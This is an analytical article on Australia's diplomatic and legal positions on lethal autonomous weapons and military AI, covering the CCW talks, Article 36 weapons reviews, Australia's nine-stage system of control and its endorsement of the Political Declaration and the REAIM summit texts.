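# Australia's international positions on military AI and lethal autonomous weapons

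## Autonomous weapons, the UN talks and Australia's first position, 2013 to 2018

Australia holds that existing international law governs lethal autonomous weapons, and that states should discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that limits particular kinds of weapon. It has called a new treaty premature but has endorsed voluntary commitments on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI).

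SafeGround (2025), an Australian campaign group, wrote that Australia "insists new international law is not required", and contrasted this with the majority of states, which want a binding instrument. In May 2025 the Australian Mission to the United Nations (2025), speaking on behalf of Australia and 20 other countries, welcomed the progress of the CCW's expert group. Australian diplomats had set out much of this position by 2018, while states were still arguing about what an autonomous weapon is.

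### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition is based on three functions. Identifying a target means recognising from sensor data that an object belongs to a class the weapon may attack. Selecting means choosing one such object, and engaging means firing at it or striking it. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC 2018) urged states to focus on critical functions such as target selection, and thought that complex definitions of autonomy were leading the talks in the wrong direction.

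States argued over the wording of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) until 2026. Lewis (2020), in *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States’ Views*, found no definition of the term in any treaty on armed conflict. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) contains nine competing descriptions from delegations. One covers any system that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Another requires a machine that can understand "higher level intent" and choose its own course of action. Weapons that meet the first description have been in service for decades, but the second is far harder to meet. Much of the disagreement over whether LAWS existed was about which description to use.

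A remotely piloted drone falls outside the functional definition because a person watching the video decides what to attack and releases the weapon, even if the aircraft can hold its course or land by itself. Delegations noted in 2018 that a highly autonomous machine can have little or no autonomy in its critical functions.

A warship's automatic missile defence is harder to classify. A close-in weapon system is a rapid-firing gun that shoots down missiles seconds before impact, too fast for an operator to approve each shot. Once the crew switches it on, it detects, selects and fires at incoming objects that fit preset parameters. It counts as an autonomous weapon under the functional test, but delegations disagreed over whether the talks should cover such systems. Some wanted to exclude existing weapons, and some thought lethality essential, which could rule out a gun that usually fires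 at missiles.

The third case is a munition that searches an area for targets. Its crew launches it without choosing a particular object, and it circles until its sensors detect a match, such as the signal of an air-defence radar. If it then attacks without human approval, it meets the definition, because the crew knew the area and the type of target but not which object it would hit or when. It falls outside the definition if it sends back a picture and an operator must approve the attack. The same model may offer both modes, so whether it meets the definition can depend on how a force uses it. One of the nine descriptions from 2018 might have excluded it in either mode, because it covered only unmanned systems "other than ammunition".

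Military AI is a much wider field than autonomous weapons and covers any use of AI by armed forces. It includes software that plans supply routes, sorts satellite images or recommends targets to a commander, none of which engages a target itself. The distinction can be unclear in practice, since an officer who approves a machine's suggestions within seconds may add little judgement. The Geneva talks dealt with weapons, and governments addressed military AI as a whole later in other forums, through the US-led Political Declaration of 2023 and the REAIM summits.

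### The law on attacks and the Geneva forum

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has three basic rules on attacks. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and to distinguish these from civilians and civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or minimise civilian harm.

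The states at the Geneva talks agreed that these rules bind the users of autonomous weapons, but disagreed about whether the rules were enough. In 2018 they affirmed by consensus that IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems".

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its restrictions on weapons are in five protocols, which states accept separately and which cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. A rule on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol. The treaty had 117 parties in November 2013, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva's *General Exchange of Views* (2013). States outside the treaty can attend meetings as observers, as Ghana, Iran, Myanmar, Oman and Zimbabwe did in 2018. The Red Cross and campaign groups also take part, but only the parties can make decisions.

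The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any party objects. This applies even to procedure. At their November 2017 meeting, the parties could not agree on a revised agenda and fell back on the August version, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). Human Rights Watch, in *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), objected that consensus lets a single state block what a majority wants, and pointed to the treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which willing states negotiated in separate processes. Those treaties banned the weapons, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. The choice of forum therefore partly determines the outcome. Keeping the matter in the CCW keeps the major military powers in the talks but gives each of them a veto.

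The form of a possible agreement mattered as much as where it was negotiated. A legally binding instrument, such as a treaty or a CCW protocol, creates duties for the states that join it, and a state that breaches them violates international law. A political declaration records what governments intend to do. Ignoring one breaks no law, though it may damage a government's standing with its partners.

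### From informal talks to a group of experts

States first discussed autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013. That November, France's ambassador, who was chairing the CCW consultations, proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts. The parties agreed and extended it to four days, as Reaching Critical Will reported in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013). The meeting took place in May 2014 and had no power to negotiate. It drew record attendance, according to UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014), and covered ethical, legal, military and technical questions.

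A second informal meeting followed in April 2015 and a third in April 2016. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the third meeting's mandate allowed the experts to agree on recommendations by consensus. They did so, and in December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body open to all parties, under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India. The GGE met for one week in November 2017 and two weeks in 2018, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Review Conference had planned two weeks for 2017, subject to funding. Australia complained in 2017 that several CCW meetings had fallen through because states had not paid their dues.

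### What Australia said

Australia supported the talks from the beginning. In November 2013 the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva backed an "informal exploratory discussion" of definitions, military utility, law and humanitarian effects. In its *National Statement on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Giles, 2015), Australia asked for another informal round so that states could understand the subject better. Neither statement took a position on a ban. By the Review Conference of December 2016, Australia was calling a ban "premature". *Statement by Australia* (Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva, 2016) supported the creation of the GGE but rejected a "sweeping prohibition".

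In November 2017, at the GGE's first session, Australia again called a sweeping prohibition premature (Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva, *Australian Statement*, 2017). A week later, at the annual meeting of the treaty's parties, it said the same of a "pre-emptive prohibition", called the CCW "the appropriate forum" and asked the parties to extend the GGE's mandate (Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 22-24 November 2017*, 2017). The foreign minister, Julie Bishop, also called a ban premature in March 2018. On 21 November 2018, Australia endorsed the forum and the mandate again in the general debate (Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, 2018). It gave its fullest reasons the same day in a separate speech on the GGE's report, published under the same title (Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva,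 *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, 2018).

Australia's main reason was that states did not yet know what they would be banning. They had no agreed definition, and no broad understanding of the technology or of how armed forces might use it. Some doubted that LAWS, as delegations described them in the GGE, existed or would ever be viable. The nine descriptions show that this was a fair account of the talks, but it is less clear whether it was a reason to wait. Some delegations thought a working definition was essential, but others replied that states could proceed without one, and negotiators often settle a treaty's definitions while drafting it.

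Another reason was the technology's possible benefits. In April 2018, the delegation said in the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva's *Australian Statement* (2018) that it wanted to discuss how new technology could make weapons more precise and help commanders meet their obligations under IHL. By November it was more definite, saying there was "no doubt" that autonomous technology provides benefits, including the avoidance of civilian casualties. It also said the GGE had neglected these benefits. The speech gave no examples or data to support this. The claim is also about autonomous technology in general, so it is a stronger argument against a broad ban than against one limited to weapons without human control.

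Australia also argued that no sensible military would build the weapons people feared most. In 2017 it spoke of the "logical impossibility" of an uncontrolled or unpredictable system having military utility or passing the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. A year later it said that such systems "have no military utility". Commanders do have strong reasons to avoid a weapon that may hit the wrong side. But if no armed force wants such weapons, a ban would barely restrict them, so the argument shows at most that a ban is unnecessary.

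It also fits poorly with another part of Australia's case. At the first GGE the delegation warned that cheap autonomous weapons could spread to "non-state armed groups or irresponsible actors". Software has no precursor materials for inspectors to trace, and companies developing civilian products by then led much of the research. Such groups do not conduct legal reviews, and some may want a weapon that a disciplined army would reject. Australia asked the GGE to discuss the danger but proposed no new rule against it.

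In its general statements of 2017 and 2018, Australia openly said that a treaty was premature, which left room for one once states understood the subject better. It only leaned towards the view that existing law suffices, which would leave much less room for a treaty. It did so by stressing that LAWS, like any weapon, must comply with IHL and that Australia "remains committed" to the existing framework for weapons reviews.

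### The call for a ban

Campaigners wanted a ban because the weapons were not yet in wide use. In *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement*, Wareham (2013) asked the CCW's parties, on behalf of 44 non-governmental organisations in 22 countries, for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, Cuba joined the call in May 2014, Chile and Costa Rica in April 2016, Argentina in December 2016, Brazil in November 2017 and Austria in April 2018. China also called for a ban in April 2018, but soon explained that it meant a ban only on using such weapons, not on developing or producing them.

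Their case was both moral and legal. Chile called it "unacceptable for a machine to decide who lives and who dies", an objection that better sensors would not remove. Chile also considered existing law insufficient, and Brazil expected some autonomous systems to prove incompatible with IHL. To answer the criticism that they were moving too fast, Chile and Costa Rica cited the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before any army had used such lasers widely in war. The precedent shows that the CCW can act early, but it is an imperfect match because a blinding laser is a specific device with a specific effect, whereas autonomy is a property that many weapons can have to different degrees.

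In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument that would ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons. France and Germany preferred a political declaration on human control and accountability. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* reports that about two dozen countries supported a binding prohibition on use. Delegates approved the session's report at 1.15 on the Saturday morning, according to UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*. They recommended only that the talks continue.

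The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots named Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States as the states that "strongly opposed" work on a treaty, a political declaration or any other new measure. UNA-UK, a member of the campaign, makes the same claim in the same words, so it is not an independent source. The GGE noted in its official report the view that "no further legal measures were needed" but did not name the states that held it. Australia's own speeches that year opposed a ban and did not mention a political declaration. Its opposition to a treaty is therefore well supported, but the claim that it also opposed a declaration rests on the campaign's account.

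Australian critics thought the country was wasting its influence. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, had called for a ban at the UN. He said in SBS's *Killer robots a 'grave threat to humanity'* that Australia had often led the way on arms control but was now "dragging our heels".

When the CCW parties met in November 2018, none of the 88 countries present objected to continuing the talks, but the same five states could not support negotiating a treaty in the CCW or anywhere else, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Handful of countries including the US and Russia hamper discussions* (2018). Australia had asked for ten days of meetings in 2019, but Russia, acting alone, got them cut to seven.

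## Australia's case for existing law and national controls, 2018 to 2023

After calling a treaty premature, Australia had to show that armed forces could keep autonomous weapons lawful without one. It made this case to the GGE in two working papers. It submitted the first, *The Australian Article 36 Review Process*, in August 2018, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The second, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, followed in March 2019.

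Australia also had a military interest in the technology. In a concept for robotics, the Australian Defence Force (2021) hoped to replace a few large, expensive platforms with many small, cheap ones to strengthen a small force within its planned budget. The same document states that existing international law covers future autonomous weapons.

### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A weapon that nobody can aim at a military target is unlawful everywhere, while another may be lawful in open desert and unlawful in a town. The Australian military lawyers Sanders and Copeland explain in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that reviewers can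 therefore reject a weapon or attach conditions to it.

Reviewers check whether the weapon is a banned type, and then whether its expected use would comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Devitt and Copeland (2021) conclude in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* that users must be reasonably confident about how an autonomous weapon will behave before they deploy it.

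That is harder to establish than a rifle's accuracy. Testers can fire a rifle many times at a known distance and count the hits. With an autonomous weapon, they also need to know whether the software recognises the right objects and whether the weapon will abort if something else enters the blast radius. The law sets no required level of performance for any of this, and Sanders (2024) argues in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* that governments must decide, as a matter of policy, what level counts as legal compliance.

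### The system of control, stage by stage

Australia's 2019 paper presented the legal review as one of a series of checks. It described a system that "incrementally builds upon itself" from design through to use, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019). Sanders compares this system to the controls on an ordinary rifle. By the time a soldier fires the rifle, the government has chosen it, testers have tried it, instructors have trained the soldier and commanders have set rules for shooting.

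Devitt and Copeland list Australia's nine stages. The example below uses an invented munition and invented decisions to show how the stages could work. In it, the navy wants a weapon that it can launch into a set area of sea, where the weapon searches for enemy warships, selects one and attacks without further approval.

In the first stage, the legal and policy framework, the government decides whether it wants such a weapon and checks the plan against Australia's treaties. It can stop the project before design begins.

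In stage two, design and development, Defence and the manufacturer decide what the munition may attack. They might load it with the radar profiles of three classes of warship and program it to break off its attack if another vessel comes too close to the target. If the engineers cannot make this work, Defence can cancel the project.

Stage three is testing, evaluation and review, which includes the Article 36 review. Testers measure how often the munition mistakes a freighter for a frigate in calm and heavy seas, and lawyers assess the results. The lawyers could reject the weapon, or approve it on the condition that crews never launch it near a shipping lane.

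Stage four is acceptance, training and certification, when the navy decides whether to take the munition into service. It checks that the delivered weapon matches the one the lawyers reviewed, and that operators understand its trouble with freighters. Only certified crews can use it. In stage five, pre-deployment selection, commanders choose weapons for a particular operation, and they leave this one ashore if the operation is in a crowded strait.

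In stage six, planners set the weapon's use parameters. They might limit it to an area of open sea 20 kilometres across, a two-hour search and one of the three classes of warship. If they cannot define an area free of civilian traffic, they rule out the launch. In stage seven, pre-deployment certification and training, the crew must pass another test, on the current software and the limits for this operation, or sail without the munition.

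Stage eight covers strategic and military controls for the use of force, and it is the only stage at which anyone assesses conditions at sea that day. The commander checks the rules of engagement, the latest intelligence and the expected harm to civilians, and stops the launch if a hospital ship is reported in the target area. Once the munition is in the air, it selects a ship within limits that people set earlier, and nobody approves its selection. In stage nine, after-action evaluation, analysts compare what the munition hit with what the commander expected. If it sank a freighter, the navy can withdraw the weapon and send it back for testing and a new review.

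Most of these checks concern the weapon in general, and even the commander's check comes before the munition has found a ship. Sanders therefore accepts that, with suitable design and limits, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes without human intervention after the decision to deploy it. But a warship might surrender during the two-hour search, or a ceasefire might begin. Sanders proposes programming the weapon, or restricting its deployment, so that it cannot strike when nobody can properly assess such factors.

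Sanders also warned that, because the system largely describes how a modern military already buys and uses weapons, a force could adopt it with little effort and in a "facile way", without examining what autonomy changes. Sanders wanted Australia to specify which legal judgements a machine may make and what standard it must meet. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) has since committed the department to lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls, which are much broader than the standards Sanders had in mind.

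### Does existing law suffice?

Australia argues that states do not need a new treaty yet because IHL covers all weapons, legal reviews catch the unlawful ones, and controls throughout a weapon's life keep the rest within lawful limits. Devitt and Copeland quote Australia as saying in 2019 that "if states uphold existing international law obligations", there was no need for a specific ban "at this time".

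States had already agreed that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but not that these weapons can comply with it. The Australian Human Rights Commission doubted that they can in *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry* (2024), a submission to a parliamentary inquiry. It thought it "arguably impossible" for AI ever to satisfy the proportionality rule, because AI cannot understand the value of human life. Under the system of control, however, people can make the proportionality judgment in advance and keep the weapon out of situations where they cannot. This is a reasonable answer for warships on an empty ocean, but a much weaker one for a city, where the number of civilians near a target can change within minutes.

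Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, told the same inquiry that IHL is a "sufficient foundational basis" but that many of its rules may need "renewed interpretation". Treaty supporters could accept both points, since states might use a treaty to agree on the new interpretation.

The premise about reviews also has a practical problem because few states conduct them. An older count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found fewer than 20 states known to have a formal review mechanism. The practice was still "far from universal" in 2024, according to the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices*. The Human Rights Commission pointed out that states need not disclose the results of their reviews, and that no mechanism exists to deal with a state that skips one.

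Australia responded by trying to help other states improve their legal reviews. The Australian Defence Force hosted an expert meeting in Sydney from 28 to 30 March 2023. To prepare for it, researchers read every written submission states had made to the CCW talks since 2013 and found "little nuance or development" in what states had said about legal reviews. They drew 18 discussion points from the submissions. Officials, academics and industry experts at the meeting expanded these into 30 "elements of possible good practice".

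A second meeting followed in Sydney from 16 to 18 April 2024. According to the meeting's report, excerpted in *Weapons* (barnoldlaw, 2024), experts attended from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They described their national practices and discussed the role of industry, the security of the weapons and how much states should share. Australia presented the meetings to the GGE in a 2024 working paper and convened a third in Geneva in March 2025 (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

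These meetings gave reviewers a common vocabulary and a draft of good practice. They are weaker evidence that more states are conducting reviews, because the 2024 report describes a community of "like-minded States", and neither Russia nor China was among the eight states. The Australian expertise also comes from a small group. Copeland chaired the 2024 meeting, and Sanders and Liivoja helped write its report. All three know the system well, and Sanders openly criticises it, but outsiders cannot check their accounts against reviews that states keep confidential.

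Weapons can also change after lawyers have approved them. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise them. The force needs new software within hours. Fully reviewing every update would make the weapon useless for much of the war, but reviewing none would soon leave soldiers using a weapon that no lawyer had assessed. The problem is harder with a system that learns during use, because its behaviour can change without an update.

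Australia answers that Defence reviews "materially modified" weapons again before using them. That leaves open which changes are material, and the 2023 Sydney meeting listed this among the main challenges. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, proposes using the review partly to tell commanders how they can use such weapons lawfully, which would help with foreseeable changes. A force could also forbid learning after the review, but the weapon would then adapt more slowly than the enemy.

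Spreading control over nine stages may also make it unclear who is responsible. If the hypothetical munition sinks a freighter, the fault could lie with a programmer, a tester, a lawyer or the commander, and each may have acted reasonably on what the others supplied. The Human Rights Commission warned of a "responsibility vacuum". Sanders raises a similar concern and wants the forces to assign duties clearly at every stage. Liivoja accepted that there might be no individual with the intent that criminal law requires, but said the state would still be responsible for using the weapon. An injured country could then hold the state to account, even if a court had no individual to punish.

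Even if Australia could meet all these objections at home, its case for relying on existing law and national controls would depend on other states doing the same. The argument is strongest for countries that have test ranges and military lawyers, and that usually follow the lawyers' advice. A treaty would not bind states that refused to join either, but it could set a common standard for those that joined.

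### The joint texts, 2019 to 2023

Australia also promoted its approach through texts it agreed on with other states. The broadest is the set of 11 Guiding Principles, which the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) affirmed and recommended to the treaty's parties, who endorsed them that November. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, reproduces the list. Under the principles, IHL applies fully, humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, and states must determine whether international law prohibits a new weapon. Others cover protection against hacking and theft, and avoiding needless restrictions on civilian technology. The last principle is that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue.

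Many of the principles matched what Australia already wanted, and none of them banned a weapon. But governments that favoured a treaty also accepted them, so the consensus shows that states agreed on a minimum, not that they thought it was enough.

In 2022 Australia, the United States and other partners submitted a paper on principles and good practices to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts. The paper repeats several of the Guiding Principles, including those on risk assessment throughout development and on the danger that terrorists might acquire the technology.

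The partners went further in the draft articles they submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts in March 2023. The first article concerns autonomous weapons that "by their nature" cannot be used in accordance with IHL. One example would be a weapon that cannot distinguish a warship from a ferry anywhere it might operate. According to The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot*, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States accept lethal autonomous weapons, provided they are not designed for use against civilians or without meaningful human intervention.

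The draft is written like a treaty, with numbered articles and prohibitions, but it adds little to what the law already forbids. IHL prohibits attacks on civilians with any weapon, and the sponsors presented their measures as ways to satisfy existing requirements. The draft mainly adds detail, with articles that cover the development and deployment of weapons as well as their use. They would not prohibit the ship-hunting munition if its tests and limits were good enough, and they contain no general ban on autonomous weapons that target people. By 2024 the draft had ten sponsors, including Poland and the three Baltic states, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

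### "Not yet ripe"

In 2023 Australia said the time was "not yet ripe" for treaty negotiations, a position close to its earlier one that a ban was premature. Its main reason in 2018 had been that states did not yet know what they would be banning. That reason was weaker by 2023, because Australia was sponsoring draft articles to prohibit some autonomous weapons even though states had not agreed on a definition. Its case against starting negotiations now depended more on the claim that existing law was enough.

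Human Rights Watch (2024) complained that Australia often highlights the technology's benefits but is less interested in explaining what its officials call "potential" risks. SafeGround had already objected in *Australia Out of the Loop* (2020) that the Department of Defence had not ruled out developing fully autonomous weapons. Before the CCW Review Conference of December 2021, it called the Australian delegation's recent comments "disappointing". In *Australia’s Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy*, it proposed a treaty that would prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and weapons that target human beings, and regulate other autonomous weapons.

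That proposal is narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons and would allow missile defence, and perhaps the munition that hunts warships, so Australia's objection to a "sweeping prohibition" does not address it. SafeGround's more fundamental objection is ethical. Its *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) argues that Defence's work on AI ethics ignores the problem of delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. It also cites a survey of Australian Defence Force Academy cadets, who were less willing to deploy with autonomous systems when humans had less control over them. The survey shows unease among future officers, but it is not evidence of whether the weapons would be lawful.

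Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* presents findings from the inquiry into the Defence Annual Report 2022–23, which held a hearing in March 2024. Defence told the inquiry that it wanted to use AI and autonomy for purposes including logistics, intelligence, targeting and strikes, and that it would not deploy a weapon it could not use lawfully. A University of Queensland research group also told the inquiry that Defence's management of AI policy was "confused and convoluted", and asked for more transparency and public consultation.

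The Human Rights Commission wanted to prohibit lethal systems that could not function with an informed human "in the loop", meaning someone who understands the system and scrutinises its output. A person who only presses a button may trust the machine too much. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank, would also accept a human "on" the loop, who supervises the weapon and can step in.

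The subcommittee sided with Defence and was "persuaded" that existing law, and Article 36 in particular, could govern autonomous weapons. It expected state responsibility to apply where no individual was responsible. It strongly urged Defence to keep meeting its Article 36 obligations, and said the department would need better ways to test AI systems and to train people in their limits. It did not answer the commission's point that outsiders cannot check the reviews. The chapter does not mention the joint statement on autonomous weapons that 70 states made at the UN General Assembly in October 2022, so it leaves open whether Australia was one of them.

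However, a Senate committee had said in a 2015 report on unmanned platforms, which Devitt and Copeland quote, that it was "not convinced" that existing law and arms control agreements alone should govern autonomous weapons. It recommended that the government support international efforts to establish a regulatory regime for them.

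## Voluntary commitments on military AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, Australia has endorsed four voluntary texts on military AI, a much wider field than autonomous weapons. They are a declaration led by the United States and the outcome documents of three summits. While endorsing these texts, Australia was telling the GGE that the time was "not yet ripe" for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### The Political Declaration

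The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). That November, it released an updated version with ten measures. The measures cover payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons, according to Steene and Jenks (2023) in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the declaration, but Jenks, a US Army adviser on the law of war, did not.

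Suppose an air force wants software that picks out missile launchers in drone footage. Under the measures, it should define what the software is for and take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to make sure it uses the software lawfully. A senior official should oversee the project, because a mistake could kill people. The engineers should keep records that the force's own staff can audit, and try to minimise unintended bias, such as a tendency to mistake one region's farm trucks for launchers.

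Testing should continue while the software is in service. If it learns from new footage, someone should monitor whether its critical safety features still work. The analysts need enough training to know its limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking. The force should be able to switch the software off if it starts making errors such as flagging school buses.

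Endorsing states agree to implement these measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out. They also agree to keep talking to each other and promote the measures elsewhere. They take on no new obligation under international law, and no outside body inspects them. The Declaration does not ban any weapon or require a person to approve each attack. Its commitment on legal review is weaker than Australia's existing obligation under Article 36. Steene and Jenks treat reviews as only one of several possible steps, alongside training in the law of war and systems for reporting violations.

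US Vice President Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. Australia published its own announcement two days later, the same week that Richard Marles, the defence minister, and Ed Husic, the industry minister, attended Britain's AI Safety Summit. In the Australian Government's *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible artificial intelligence in the military* (2023), Marles said Australia recognised the importance of responsible AI "in a civilian and military context". Penny Wong, the foreign minister, said the growing use of AI had to fit Australia's efforts to shape a region that is "stable, prosperous, secure and respectful of sovereignty". Husic spoke of a responsibility to help ensure AI changes the world for the better. None of them mentioned autonomous weapons or announced any changes to how Defence works.

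The number of endorsers reached 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. It had risen to 54 by March 2024, when the US State Department hosted the endorsing states' first plenary meeting, and the department listed 58 that November. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) lists Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs of three new working groups. One group would cover assurance, which means showing that a system is reliable enough to use. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push for safer* (2024) reported that the agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's methods. All the endorsing states planned to meet again the following year.

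The United States wrote the Declaration and ran its meetings. The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. That October the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, although it had previously supported UN action on the subject, and warned of "a global governance regime". The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 allows "any lawful use" of the technology. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that US officials still discuss AI with allies, but that the administration opposes working with international bodies on AI frameworks.

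### From The Hague to A Coruña

The REAIM summits had a broader base from the start. The Netherlands organised the first one with South Korea, and some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The summit's outcome document, the Call to Action (REAIM, 2023), does not use the word "weapon" in any of its 25 points. Those who joined it promised to work to keep humans responsible for decisions made with military AI, and invited states to write national strategies and exchange good practice. They also acknowledged that armed forces may fall behind if they adopt AI late, but may cause accidental harm if they adopt it without enough testing.

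More than 60 countries had endorsed the text by the close of the summit, the Dutch foreign minister said (Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*). A month later, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* put the number at 57. Australia endorsed it, as did the United States and China. Russia was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that did not. Human rights experts complained that the text was not binding and did not deal with dangers such as AI-guided drones, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

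The second summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. Representatives of more than 90 states attended its ministerial meeting, and 61 states supported the resulting Blueprint for Action, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) is more specific than its predecessor and identifies AI-enabled weapons and software that supports combat decisions as uses that may need particular attention. Its supporters agreed that responsibility can never pass to a machine. They also called for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force, but left each state to decide what is appropriate.

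The United States signed the Blueprint, but China and about 30 other states at the summit did not (DW, *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*, 2024). Just Security attributes China's refusal mainly to a passage calling for human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, considered that passage one of the three most important, along with those on legal reviews and data. Australia also joined the Blueprint, and because it has no nuclear weapons, the nuclear passage had little effect on it.

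Support had shrunk by the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Officials from 85 countries attended (Capacity, *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*, 2026), but only 35 countries endorsed the Pathways to Action, and the United States and China did not (Horowitz and Kahn, *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*). Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments wary of signing joint texts (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). According to a commentator cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China refused because it found terms such as "responsible use" vague and feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance of the technology.

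The REAIM organisers wanted the Pathways to turn the earlier principles into procedures. The Pathways invite states to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails and test each system against the uses they have defined for it. Software that advises commanders should "support, not replace" human judgement. States should also anticipate advances, possibly including artificial general intelligence, that could outpace their testing methods. Many of the recommendations are mild even for a voluntary text. For example, states need only "consider" risk assessments before deployment and "encourage" the appointment of an official such as a chief responsible AI officer.

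The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) is a running list of endorsers that has grown to 45 states, including Australia. Ten of them probably joined the original 35 after the summit. The list gives no joining dates, so Australia may have been one of the ten. No ministerial announcement of its endorsement has been found, nor any record of who represented it in A Coruña.

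### Australia's submission and Wong's speech

After the Seoul summit, its organisers took the subject to the UN General Assembly. On 24 December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. In the resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Australia's reply is its fullest account of how the voluntary texts fit with existing law.

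The Australian Government's *Australia’s Submission to the UN Secretary-General’s Report* (2025), dated 7 August, bases the duties on existing law: IHL, human rights law and the legal review of new weapons. REAIM and the Political Declaration help states agree on how to use military AI responsibly in practice. Australia proposed no new legal rule and asked for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" to governance, a phrase also used in the Blueprint. It presented its workshops on legal reviews as part of the same effort, and said it had contributed to a new UN portal where states can share information about their reviews.

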